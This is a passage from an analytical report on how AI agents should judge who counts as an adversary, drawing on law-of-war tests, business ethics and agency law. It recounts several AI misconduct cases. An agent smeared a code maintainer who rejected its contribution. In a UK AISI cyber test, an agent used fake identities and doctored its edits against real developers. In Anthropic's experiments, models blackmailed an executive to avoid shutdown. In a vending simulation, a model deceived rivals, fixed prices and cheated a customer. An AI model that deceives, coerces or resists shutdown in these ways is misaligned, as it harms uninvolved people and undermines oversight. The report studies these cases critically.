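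The agent can apply this rule without deciding whether anyone is hostile. The rule is status-based because it withholds authority from all outsiders, but it rarely harms them. An honest mechanic loses nothing if the agent reads his report without taking orders from him. The rule can also prevent some attacks that the agent fails to recognize, such as one by a dishonest seller.

Some of OpenAI's limits protect everyone, whatever they have done, so a buyer can't remove them by showing that the seller is dishonest. The root rules mostly prohibit conduct that could contribute to catastrophe, directly cause people physical harm, break the law or undermine the ranking of instructions. OpenAI also says it will not allow its models to be used for manipulation.

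Where those limits don't apply, OpenAI relies on broader advice about side effects. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists considerations such as keeping actions proportionate to the objective and avoiding unpleasant surprises and steps that can't be undone. The model must balance these against finishing the task quickly and well. An agent that suspected forgery would therefore have good reason to stop relying on the service record before publicly accusing the seller, because an accusation is much harder to take back.

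Under this advice, whether harm is "proportionate" depends on the objective, not on the other person's conduct. An agent might therefore accept more harm to the seller because the buyer badly needed the lorry, even if the seller had been honest. Similarly, in war, a more important target can justify more harm to nearby civilians. But those civilians are bystanders, whereas the seller may be the person the agent is acting against, so his conduct seems at least as relevant as how much the buyer wants to win.

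OpenAI does not want its models to pursue the goal of benefiting humanity on their own initiative. An agent that punished a seller to protect honest commerce would exceed its instructions, even if the seller deserved it. Anthropic gives Claude more room for ethical judgement. This could help Claude recognise misconduct that no instruction covers, but it also creates more opportunities for Claude to misjudge what people deserve.

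Both companies admit that their models do not always follow these documents. OpenAI usually aims to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of how its models currently behave, and says that training can accidentally teach the wrong thing. Cases are therefore needed to show how AI agents treat people who get in their way.

### A maintainer who refused some code

Matplotlib is a free software library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Its maintainers decide which outside contributions to accept. In February 2026 an account on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code, proposed a small speed improvement. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, closed the proposal.

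Willison (2026) writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the code was clearly AI-generated and that the account was running on OpenClaw, software for operating autonomous AI agents. The agent replied to Shambaugh with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice. In his own post of the same title on The Shamblog, Shambaugh describes this as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code.

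Shambaugh had only said no to the agent. Deciding what goes into the library was part of his role, and he had not deceived the agent or interfered with its work elsewhere. Even in war, on the ICRC's reading, refusing to help an army does not count as harming it.

If Shambaugh rejected the code because an AI had written it, the accusation of prejudice has some basis, since he was using a status-based criterion himself. One can reasonably object that good code is good whoever writes it. But a status rule needs less justification when it does less damage, and the agent lost only the chance to have its change included. Because the library is free software, anyone who wanted the faster version could have made the change in their own copy.

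Public criticism can also be an ordinary way to dispute a decision. Programmers often argue about rejected code, and the agent could have published speed measurements or asked another maintainer to look again. Attacking Shambaugh personally was different because it was meant to punish him for refusing the code, whether or not the code was any good. A maintainer who expects this treatment may accept bad code to avoid it.

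The agent's operator was at first unknown. Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a summary of one of Shambaugh's later posts, reports that the operator came forward anonymously and described a setup with minimal supervision and models from several providers. This account supports Shambaugh's view that the agent acted autonomously, but an anonymous operator has an obvious reason to play down their own role. The case also can't show how often agents respond this way, because those that accept a refusal politely are unlikely to be reported.

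### Strangers mistaken for part of a test

The most serious case took place during a safety test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI set AI agents a cybersecurity challenge on simulated computer networks. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs by seven models. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real people and organisations on the internet, across ten of the runs.

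| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

In the worst incident, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to press one of them to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent deceptive messages and files directly to people. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

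According to a diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026), the agent searched GitHub for keywords related to its task and found a project that it apparently mistook for part of the test. The people on this project were not part of the test. A keyword match is very weak evidence that someone is a legitimate target. Since no maintainer of a public project was one, any match the agent acted on would have been wrong, just as a classifier that looks for members of a group is wrong about everyone it flags in a district where the group has no members.

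When the agent considered whether its surroundings were real, it wrote, "It seems more likely that we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real." Even so, it appears to have wrongly concluded that the developers were part of the test scenario, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI more cautiously describes the evidence as mixed and cannot yet say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

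Judged by conduct, the agent was the attacker. The maintainers were running their project, and the outsider who warned that the code was malicious was protecting other users. The agent treated the warning as an obstacle. It denied the charge and used a second fake account to vouch for the code. Its summarised reasoning includes a plan to delay that comment by a few minutes so it would seem independent.

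The people on the other side, by contrast, defended themselves without harming anyone. They rejected the code and warned other users, and one person opened the suspicious material inside an isolated system. GitHub later worked with AISI to remove what the agent had left behind.

#### How much the numbers show

The table shows Mythos 5 misbehaving in nine runs, about a fifth of its total. These runs were not independent, since AISI says most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts and materials. Later agents found and used them. An error about who is a legitimate target could spread in the same way.

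The test conditions were also unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters meant to block misuse. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope. These conditions made the behaviour more likely, and Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents tested this way had attacked real targets.

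They do not explain everything, since some agents went out of bounds even when they had the instructions needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI never instructed any agent to deceive, and attributes the deception to the agent's persistence in trying to complete its task. The case shows that an agent can deceive strangers, but not how often one would do so with its ordinary safeguards in place.

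### An executive who made a lawful decision

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments on 16 models from several developers. In the best-known experiment, a model ran the email system of an invented company. It read emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. The experiment tested whether the model would use the affair to stop him.

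In the version where the model faced replacement and its assigned goal also conflicted with the company's new direction, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs. The rate was 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. In a more extreme and contrived scenario, most of the models would cancel an emergency alert and let an executive die.

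The executive in the blackmail experiment had decided to replace a piece of his company's software, as he had the authority to do. Switching off the model would have hurt its chances of pursuing its goal, but he had no obligation to keep using it as an email assistant. His affair was unrelated to that decision. The model could use the affair to pressure him, but it was not evidence that he was acting against the company. Under a conduct-based criterion, it could not justify threatening him over the shutdown, even if one thought the affair very wrong.

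The model could instead have argued to the executive, or to his colleagues, that the replacement was a mistake. An employee who disagreed with a decision might do either without treating the executive as an enemy.

Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the model few obvious ways to protect its goal without causing harm, and placed the damaging emails where the model would find them. Ordinary office work seldom presents such a clear-cut choice, and the models may have noticed that the scenario was artificial. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs when it wrote that it believed the situation was real, compared with 6.5% when it wrote that it was in a test. This difference can be read as a warning about real deployments, but what a model writes about its situation may not reflect everything that influenced its behaviour.

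Telling the models not to use personal information as leverage reduced the blackmail but did not eliminate it. Anthropic has reported that Claude models released since late 2025 almost never blackmail anyone in this test, but the scenario had been public for months by then, so newer models may recognise it. The AISI incident is another reason not to conclude too much from the improvement, because a later Claude model deceived people in a setting that nobody had designed to elicit deception.

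### Rivals, suppliers and customers

Competition should be the easiest case for a test of who counts as an adversary, because the participants are opponents from the start. Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI models run businesses, has built a simulation in which several models run competing vending machines. The models buy stock, set prices, and email suppliers and one another. The model with the most money at the end wins.

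In February 2026 Andon Labs reported on how Claude Opus 4.6 had played. Some of its conduct was ordinary commerce, such as selling sweets at a large mark-up to a rival that had run short of stock. The rival was free to refuse, and the rules of competition do not require anyone to sell to a struggling competitor at a low price.

Opus 4.6 also steered rivals who asked about suppliers towards expensive ones. It was entitled to keep its good suppliers secret, but presenting bad advice as help is deceptive. The rivals had done nothing except compete and ask a question. The American rule on competition for prospective customers would permit the mark-up because they were rivals, but the misleading advice would at least risk counting as wrongful means.

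How the model treated people did not depend on whether they were rivals. It cooperated with its competitors at customers' expense by persuading them to agree on prices, which would be illegal in most real markets. It falsely told suppliers that it bought only from them. It also promised a customer a refund and then kept the money, although the customer had only complained about a faulty product and was not an opponent in any useful sense.

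Andon Labs had told the models to do whatever it took to maximise their bank balance, and Opus 4.6 sometimes referred to its surroundings as a simulation. People who bluff in card games aren't necessarily liars elsewhere, and a model that recognises a simulation may likewise behave differently with real customers. But a business owner could give a real agent much the same instruction, and would probably not expect it to cheat customers.

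### Adversaries or obstacles?

In all four cases an AI agent acted against people who had committed no hostile act. The agents may have wrongly classified these people as adversaries, but an agent could behave the same way without classifying anyone. It might find that a person was preventing it from finishing its task and choose a way to get past them.

A clearer criterion may help an agent that misjudges whether someone is an adversary, but if the agent never checks, even a perfect criterion will change nothing until something makes the agent apply it.

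Most of the evidence fits the second explanation at least as well as the first. AISI traces the attack on the software project to an agent that kept searching for ways to reach its goal. The summarised reasoning about the second fake account concerns how to make the deception work, not whether the maintainers deserved it. In the vending simulation, Opus 4.6 cooperated with rivals and cheated customers when doing so was profitable, which would be odd if it were sorting people into friends and enemies.

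The blog post about Shambaugh looks more like hostility, because it accused him of wrongdoing. But an agent can write a convincing complaint about someone without holding any lasting view of that person, because language models learn from human writing, which includes many angry posts about rejected work.

The apparent conclusion that the developers belonged to AISI's test comes closest to a status judgement, though the category seems to have been "part of the exercise" rather than "enemy". The effect on the developers was much the same, because they lost the protection that strangers would normally have.

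Anthropic's blackmail experiments could have separated the two explanations by varying the executive's conduct. For example, one executive could be replacing the system to save money and another to hide a theft. If a model blackmailed both equally often, it would be responding to the threat of replacement, whereas different rates would mean that the executive's conduct also affected its behavior. Blackmail would be wrong in both cases. The main versions varied the model's goals and whether it faced replacement, but in all of them the executive had done nothing wrong to the company.

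## Which criterion should an AI use?

Before acting against someone, an AI agent could check the person's role in the contest, what the person has done, or role for some purposes and conduct for others. Alternatively, it could make no such judgement, keep to the law and its instructions, and leave the decision to a human.

In an honest sale of a lorry, the buyer's agent would act in much the same way under all four answers. Its actions would differ between them if the seller forged a service record or someone outside the sale obstructed the agent.

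### Role

The seller wants a high price and the buyer wants a low one. Under a status-based criterion, the seller's role in this conflict is enough to make him an opponent, so the buyer's agent can bargain against him from the first message even if he has done nothing wrong.

Joseph Heath defends a version of this view in *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (2007). He argues that much of everyday morality stops people from pursuing their own interests in ways that leave everyone involved worse off. Competition deliberately encourages this behavior because outsiders gain from it.

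Suppose two dealers each sell five lorries a month at a profit of £2,000 per lorry, so each makes £10,000. If one cuts her price by £500, she sells nine and makes £13,500, while the other sells two and makes £4,000. He then has to cut his price too, and each dealer sells six lorries and makes £9,000. Both dealers would have done better if neither had cut prices. But their original ten customers save £5,000 between them, which is more than the £2,000 the dealers lose, and two more people get a lorry.

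The Golden Rule gives the wrong answer here. Heath does not want a petrol station owner to ask, before lowering her prices, how she would like it if the station across the street did the same.

He also objects to codes of business ethics that set one standard for everyone a company deals with. A standard high enough for colleagues would forbid competition, while one low enough to allow competition would let managers use sharp practice on their own staff. An AI agent that owed everyone equal loyalty would have a similar problem. When negotiating for a buyer, it would have to tell the seller the most the buyer would pay.

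Heath permits hard bargaining and aggressive pricing, but not deception or pushing costs onto other people. The permission ends with the contest, as when a player knocks an opponent down and offers him a hand after the whistle. An opponent's cheating does not widen it. Heath thinks the pressure of losing to a cheat may excuse cheating in return, but never justifies it. He compares this kind of business ethics to a Geneva Convention.

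His argument even requires rivals to keep competing. If the two dealers agreed not to cut prices, they would be kinder to each other, but their customers would pay more. In the vending simulation, the model that talked its competitors into fixing prices failed in its role by cooperating with them.

In *Ethics for Adversaries*, the philosopher Arthur Applbaum (2000) argues more broadly that institutions and the roles they create "ordinarily cannot mint moral permissions" to do what would otherwise be wrong. He thinks the usual defences confuse a claim that may be true with a stronger one that is false. For example, politicians may expect their opponents to slander them, but they do not consent to it. Heath quotes a similar example from Applbaum, in which someone buys a used car fully expecting the dealer to deceive him, but the dealer still has no right to do so.

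Applbaum also asks how someone can have a duty to do for a client what it would be wrong to do for himself. He imagines a country called Badland, where people deceive and poison each other for their own benefit. In neighbouring Roland, everyone appoints a trustee, and the trustees do the same things to each other's clients. The harm is the same, but the people of Roland are proud of their virtue because they are doing their professional duty. Applbaum argues that a promise to wrong someone has no moral force. AI agents nearly always act for someone else, so if the trustees' excuse were valid, it would cover almost anything the agents did.

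He does find one defence promising, which is that people who willingly benefit from a cooperative scheme should bear their share of its burdens. Under strict conditions, this may permit tactics that would otherwise be wrong. A dealer who bluffs every day about his lowest price could hardly complain if a buyer bluffed about her highest, but a pensioner selling the only lorry she has ever owned could. An agent whose developer forbids it to lie would have to bargain without bluffing, even with the dealer.

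Applbaum's argument is a weak objection to ordinary moves in a contest, because most of them, such as offering less than the asking price, need no special permission. It is a stronger objection to the idea that we may deceive or smear people because they are on the other side. Heath largely agrees, since he thinks competition provides at best "a set of highly specific exemptions" from particular obligations. So his defence of role supports bargaining hard with an honest seller, but gives no reason to block or report the seller.

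### Conduct

Under the conduct-based criterion, the seller becomes an adversary only if he commits a specific harmful act, such as forging the service record. Until then, the agent has no more reason to act against him than against the mechanic.

A conduct-based criterion protects people who stand in an agent's way without having done anything wrong, such as the maintainer who refused the code and the executive who decided to replace a piece of software. It also lets accused people dispute the accusation. A seller accused of forging a record can ask the garage for its copy, but if he were treated as an adversary just for being the seller, he would have nothing to disprove. The criterion also covers people with no role at all, such as a stranger who floods a shop's website with false orders for fun.

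A conduct-based criterion doesn't explain ordinary bargaining. If an honest seller is not an opponent in any sense, it is unclear why the agent may hide the buyer's highest price from him or try to get the lorry for less than he hoped. An agent that treated both sides alike would be a mediator, which is not what the buyer asked for. A defender of the criterion can reply that the agent can bargain with someone without judging him to be an adversary. That is reasonable, but it concedes that role matters for some purposes.

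### Role for moves, conduct for defence

Under the combined answer, the seller's role permits ordinary competitive moves against him, so the agent may make a low offer at once. Only his conduct can permit defensive measures, so the agent may not report him to the sales platform until it has evidence of the forgery.

A mistake about role usually does little harm, because at worst someone gets a low offer or an unwelcome question. A mistake about conduct can make an honest trader lose his account. It therefore makes sense to let an agent act on thin evidence about role but require much stronger evidence about conduct.

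Under the combined answer, an agent that has not asked whether anyone is an adversary may make only ordinary moves. This default is useful because many of the agents in the incidents and experiments seem never to have asked. The agent still has to notice when it is about to go beyond ordinary moves, which is harder than it sounds. It may compare a rival's prices with its own or hire away one of the rival's drivers, but it may not tell the rival's customers that the rival is about to go bankrupt unless it has good evidence.

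Applbaum suggests judging an action by whether one could give each person it burdens a reason that he would accept if he were reasonable. An honest seller could accept that a buyer may shop around, because he can also look for other buyers. But he could not accept a forged inspection report, however much the buyer needed the money.

This leaves the problem of legitimate opponents who use rough tactics within the rules. A seller who sets a false deadline to hurry the buyer has behaved badly but may not have broken any rule. The agent can ignore the deadline without deciding that the seller is an adversary.

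### Law, authority and human judgement

The last answer is that an AI should not decide who is an adversary. It should stay within the law and the authority its principal gave it, and ask a human about anything else. If the service record looked forged, the agent would stop the purchase, show the buyer the discrepancy and let her decide whether to report the seller.

This approach borrows from agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, point out that computer scientists usually consider only the agent and the person who gives it a goal, while agency law also considers the third parties the agent deals with. Third parties need to know that the agent represents someone so they can decide whether to deal with that person and know whom to hold to the contract.

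Agency law also deals with incomplete instructions. In one of Riedl and Desai's examples, someone tells an agent to send a document overnight, to arrive by 10 a.m., for at most $100. The agent may reasonably choose a $95 courier over the $75 postal service if the post has been unreliable. An agent who spends $150 exceeds the authority given and may have to pay the extra $50. By the same reasoning, an instruction to buy a lorry covers asking for its service history, but hardly covers publishing an attack on the seller.

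The gaps widen as the goal becomes more general. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) considers an agent told to "make $1 million" on a retail web platform from a $100,000 investment. He asks whether the agent may use any platform to make a profit, and how often it must ask for consent. Someone who gave an employee this instruction would expect her to know that it did not include sabotaging other shops.

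Even explicit authority has limits, because a principal cannot authorise an agent to break the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design agents that are loyal to their principals only within the law. It contrasts these with "AI henchmen", which would break the law for their principals when they expected to get away with it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that would follow the rules that bind a human doing the same work, whether or not those rules legally bind an AI. An agent marketing a product, for example, would have to avoid fraud.

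The strongest argument for this approach is that the law has more legitimacy than a developer's rules. Legislatures and courts make law in public and can be held to account, at least in a democracy, whereas a private company writes most of the rules an AI follows. It seems more modest for an AI to follow public rules than to apply its developer's theory of who deserves hostile treatment.

But defenders of this approach acknowledge that it leaves some questions open. O'Keefe and colleagues think the case is strongest for high-stakes work such as government, are unsure when such requirements are justified elsewhere, and don't insist that agents obey every law. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) still calls law-following agents a "plausibly desirable" technology. Kolt and colleagues treat the law as a minimum standard, and note that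 an agent may have to work out which country's law applies when its user, its servers and the people it affects are in different places. They also warn that legal concepts such as intent may not suit AI systems.

The law sets only a lower bound on conduct, and it permits a good deal of cruelty. For example, an agent might lawfully publicise a restaurant critic's past bankruptcy to discredit her review. Heath similarly calls the law "a blunt instrument" because legislators cannot foresee every way of defeating the purpose of a market.

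Asking a human also has drawbacks. Suppose someone sends a shop 100 false orders a minute at three in the morning. If the agent waits an hour for the owner to wake up, she will have 6,000 orders to cancel. More generally, Kolt doubts that people can monitor agents that work at superhuman speed and scale. The owner could authorise a temporary block in advance, but she would still need to choose a criterion for triggering it.

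The buyer is a party to the contest. If she has just discovered a forged record, she may be too angry to judge the seller fairly, and an agent that does whatever she decides gives him no protection beyond what the law provides. A human decision is most valuable where the human has better information than the agent or can be held responsible for a serious step.

Software can enforce some limits without anyone's judgement. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) use agency law as "a specification of harms to avoid" and look for technical ways to avoid those harms, because software does not respond to penalties as human agents do. Much of their solution relies on APIs, the interfaces through which programs request services from each other. A payment system can reject a purchase above the user's credit limit, and a bank can often reverse a mistaken one. These controls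 work less well for reputations, because an accusation cannot be reversed the way a payment can.

The law and the principal's authority work better as outer limits than as a complete answer. Within those limits, the agent can use the combined answer to decide what to do when a lawful step would hurt someone who has done nothing wrong, and the human can use it to decide what to look for when the agent asks.

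### Translating the three tests

The combined answer needs a definition of hostile conduct. The ICRC's three tests can provide one if they are adapted to contests in which nobody may use force. The adaptation below is this report's own, not the work of the ICRC, Melzer or any of the writers on AI discussed above, and it has no legal standing.

An agent would treat someone as an adversary, and so consider defensive measures, only if all three of these were true:

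- **Wrongful harm:** the act breaks the law or the accepted rules of the contest, and is likely to harm the principal or someone else affected by the contest.
- **Direct causation:** the person committed the act, ordered it, or knowingly played an integral part in carrying it out.
- **Contest nexus:** an observer could reasonably see the act as designed to damage the principal, or to gain an advantage at the principal's expense.

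#### Wrongful harm

An act can meet Melzer's threshold of harm without being wrongful, because soldiers may attack an enemy who is fighting lawfully. In peacetime contests, the criterion must also require the act to be wrongful. A rival who wins a £50,000 order with a better offer does more damage than a seller whose forged record costs the buyer £500, but only the seller has done anything to justify a defensive measure.

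As in Melzer's test, likely harm is enough, so an agent that spots the forgery before the buyer pays does not have to wait for her to lose money. The agent should judge wrongfulness by the law and by rules the person could have known, such as the platform's terms of sale. If it used its own sense of fairness, a seller could not know beforehand what would count against him.

#### Direct causation

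Requiring causation keeps an AI from treating everyone connected with a company as an adversary. If a rival firm's manager forges safety certificates, the firm's receptionist, tyre supplier and customers have not taken part, even though they all help to keep the firm in business. The manager's assistant has taken part if she knowingly prepared the forgeries, but not if she posted them in sealed envelopes without knowing what was inside.

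The knowledge requirement is similar to the rule for firms that take on strikers' work. An agent without evidence that someone knew can still refuse to rely on a certificate, because refusing doesn't accuse anyone.

For the same reason, a shop can refuse traffic from a hijacked computer without treating its owner as an attacker. The block may still inconvenience the owner, so the agent should keep it as narrow and brief as it can.

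#### Contest nexus

The nexus requirement excludes wrongs unrelated to the contest. Unpaid parking fines or an affair would not make a seller an adversary in the sale of his lorry.

It also excludes self-defence, honest criticism, reporting and law enforcement, even when they badly damage the principal. A seller who warns other sellers after the buyer's agent sends him a false inspection report is defending himself. A safety inspector who orders the buyer's lorries off the road is enforcing the law. Without these exclusions, an agent could provoke resistance by its own misconduct and then treat that resistance as hostile, much as the Mythos 5 agent treated a warning about its code as an obstacle.

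The exclusions cover people who are honestly mistaken, but not someone who only pretends to do one of these things, such as a man who knowingly files a false complaint to get a competitor suspended.

The translated test covers an act that harms one side without supporting another, which follows Schmitt rather than Melzer. This suits an online shop better, because a prankster who floods it with orders may not be supporting anyone, and the shop can filter out the orders long before the police could identify the sender.

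#### An end point and a limit

A defensive measure should end when the harm has stopped and is no longer likely to resume, or on a date fixed at the start, whichever comes first. The agent can renew it only with new evidence that the harm is continuing or likely to return. If the seller withdraws the forged record and the garage confirms a genuine one, the agent should resume talking to him and tell the platform about the correction. It may keep checking his documents, which is a sensible precaution with any seller.

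The measures should be lawful, within the agent's authority, and no more harmful than needed to stop the wrong. An agent could decline the forged document, then pause the purchase, then report the listing if the seller kept using the document. It would need a human's approval before doing anything it could not easily undo, such as making a public accusation. The seller's misconduct, however serious, would not permit the agent to lie, threaten or break into a computer. These limits resemble Part IX of the ICRC's guidance, but they are easier to justify here because someone who declines a document rarely risks their life by doing so.

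### Eight people

The table applies the four answers to eight people, all of whom are assumed to have acted honestly except the person sending false orders. Here, "hostile witness" means someone whose evidence hurts the principal's case.

| Person | Role | Conduct | Role for moves, conduct for defence | Law, authority and human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival's sales agent | Opponent while competing for the order | Not an adversary | Offer the customer a better deal; take no defensive measures | Compete within the law and the principal's instructions |
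| Opposing counsel | Opponent in the case | Not an adversary | Challenge the arguments; take no defensive measures | Follow court rules; the principal's lawyer decides on further steps |
| A hostile witness | Unclear: helps one side without joining it | Not an adversary | Help to test the evidence; take no defensive measures | Suggest questions; the principal's lawyer decides whether to ask them |
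| A critical reviewer | Not an opponent | Not an adversary | Correct errors or improve the product | Draft a reply for the principal to approve |
| A journalist | Not an opponent | Not an adversary | Answer, correct errors or decline to comment | Ask the principal what to disclose |
| A maintainer who refuses code | Not an opponent | Not an adversary | Improve the code or accept the refusal | Follow the project's rules; ask before pursuing it further |
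| Someone flooding a site with false orders | Opponent only if on a rival's side | Adversary while the flood lasts or is likely to resume | Filter the orders and report the sender if known | Use any filter already authorised and alert the principal |
| The owner of a hijacked computer | Not an opponent | Not an adversary | Refuse the harmful traffic and try to warn the owner | Use any filter already authorised; never break into the computer |

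Judging by role works well for the sales agent and opposing counsel, who expect someone to oppose them. It works badly for the person flooding the shop's site with orders, because the shop would have to find out whether he worked for a rival before it could classify him, even though the orders are false either way.

The role of adversary can expand to include people who have not taken a side. A witness, for example, may have seen an accident by chance and have no interest in who wins the case. If she became an adversary because her testimony helped the other side, so would anyone who told an inconvenient truth. An AI can help a lawyer find weaknesses in her evidence without treating her as an adversary, since courts want both parties to test what witnesses say.

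For most of the eight, the recommended behaviour is similar in the last two columns. It differs more if the principal is vindictive. Suppose a restaurant owner tells an agent to find embarrassing but true facts about the reviewer's private life and send them to her employer. If this is lawful and the owner has plainly authorised it, an agent that considered only law and authority might comply. Under the combined answer, the agent would have to refuse because the reviewer has done nothing wrong.

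Any of these people could become an adversary if the facts changed. A reviewer who invents food poisoning and demands £500 to delete her review has acted wrongfully to get money from the restaurant, and the agent could report the review to the website. Opposing counsel who knowingly files a forged email also meets the tests. The agent should then tell the lawyer it works for, who can raise it with the judge. Courts have their own procedure for dealing with forgery, and an agent that tried to punish counsel by other means would bypass it.

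### Objections

#### Repeat offenders

A conduct rule seems to encourage people to attack, stop and attack again, as in the revolving door problem in war. The person flooding the shop might send 100 false orders a minute for an hour every Friday and behave perfectly in between.

The agent can use what it learns from the first flood to recognise later ones faster. If it takes ten minutes to recognise the first flood, it lets in 1,000 false orders. If it then watches for the same pattern and needs only one minute, it lets in 100 orders during each later flood. Over ten Fridays, the shop receives 1,900 false orders. A permanent block after the first attack would have limited the total to 1,000, provided that the attacker kept using the same address. Without that block, the shop has 900 more orders to cancel, but it doesn't permanently shut out everyone else who uses the address.

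The agent can also make each block longer than the last, as long as each has an end date. This relies on predicting that the person will attack again, and Melzer rejects such predictions for civilians in war. But a mistake here makes someone wait before placing an order, whereas in war it may kill someone who has given up fighting. An agent can reasonably tolerate more mistakes when they do less damage and can be put right.

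The reply is weaker when one more offence would be disastrous. If a former contractor has twice tried to disable a hospital's emergency systems, the hospital should not restore his access just because he hasn't tried again for a month. It can withhold access without treating him as a permanent enemy, because nobody is entitled to control a hospital's computers. If he keeps trying, the hospital should turn to the police or seek a court order rather than rely on an agent to invent harsher measures.

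#### Partial and false evidence

An AI agent sees only part of what people do, so an honest mistake can look like a forgery. For example, the agent may have a seller's messages and a scan of the service record, but no record of the phone call in which a mechanic gave the seller the wrong date.

Other people can also plant evidence. A dishonest bidder might open an account in an honest rival's name and use it to send the agent a forged inspection report. If the agent blocks the rival, the dishonest bidder wins. A conduct rule gives people a reason to try this, because faked misconduct can turn the agent against someone.

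The agent can reduce the danger by acting first on whatever the evidence most directly concerns. A doubtful report is a good reason to stop relying on it, but a weaker reason to act against the person whose name is on it. Before going further, the agent can contact the garage that supposedly issued the report and ask the rival, at an address it already has, whether the account is his. The dishonest bidder who planted the report then gains a short delay instead of the sale.

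Independent checks matter even when nobody is cheating. When real offenders are rare, a rule that is usually right about each person can still produce mostly false accusations, as can happen with classifiers that search for members of an armed group. An agent that handles thousands of sales a day could make many such mistakes before anyone noticed.

Role is no safer than conduct as a basis for defensive measures, since it is just as easy to forge. Someone can pretend to work for a rival or add a name to a list of enemies. Letting a human decide helps if she can check things the agent cannot, but not if she looks at the same forged report and approves it in 20 seconds. These replies don't remove the problem, but they support keeping automatic measures mild and reversible, and treating people as real if there is any doubt about whether they are part of a test.

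#### A principal who names enemies

A principal may tell an agent that a journalist is an enemy, or that everyone who works for a certain company is dishonest. An agent that accepts this is using a status-based criterion and letting the principal decide who belongs to the category.

Principals often know things that an agent does not. A shopkeeper may remember that a customer threatened her staff last year, and the agent would be foolish to disregard her just because it has no recording of the threat. It should treat what she says as evidence about the customer's conduct and weigh it by how specific it is. Unlike "He is one of them", the statement "He threatened my cashier on Tuesday" gives the agent something to assess.

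How much evidence the agent needs should also depend on who bears the consequences. The shopkeeper can usually refuse to deal with someone, subject to laws such as those against discrimination. She doesn't have to prove that a journalist did anything wrong before telling her agent not to answer him, because she could ignore him herself. But if she wants the agent to complain to his editor or warn other shops about him, her dislike is not enough, because she is trying to change how other people treat him.

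Applbaum's argument about hired hands supports this limit, because a principal cannot give an agent a permission that she does not have. Agency law sets a similar limit for illegal acts. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) quotes O'Keefe and colleagues, who explain that human agents keep an independent obligation to obey the law. This stops principals from "unjustly benefitting by externalizing harms" to third parties through their agents.

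An agent that follows this rule will sometimes disappoint a principal whose suspicion is correct. The journalist may be working for a rival, and the principal may be unable to prove it. The principal can still make the complaint in her own name and take responsibility for it if she is wrong.

#### Reading the tests too widely

Someone determined to find an adversary could satisfy the tests by calling a bad review defamation, a refusal obstruction, or a low offer bad faith. Language models are good at producing plausible arguments, so an agent that has already chosen a course of action could produce one for treating almost anyone as an adversary.

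One remedy is to settle the most common cases beforehand. Competing, refusing, criticising, testifying, reporting a suspected wrong and enforcing the law should never count as hostile by themselves. The same should apply to a decision by someone with the authority to correct, replace or switch off the agent. The agent would need evidence of a separate wrong, such as a bribe or a forged document, before treating someone who does any of these things as an adversary.

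Before taking a defensive measure, the agent could also record what the person did, which rule it broke, what evidence there is and when the measure will end. The record would need specific facts, such as an altered mileage figure and the garage's original. Writing "the seller is acting adversarially" would not be enough. The record would not prove that the agent's reasoning was honest, but a human could check it and the accused person could answer it. The chance to answer matters because a broad test becomes more dangerous without it, as Ohlin warned about using criminal-law tests to choose targets in war.

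The agent can also test its interpretation by applying it to its own side. If the seller's failure to mention a scratch counts as fraud, the buyer's failure to mention that she is desperate for a lorry might count too. The Golden Rule is a poor guide to whether a dealer should cut her prices, as Heath rightly says, but it is a better guide to accusations because a definition of cheating has to apply to both sides.
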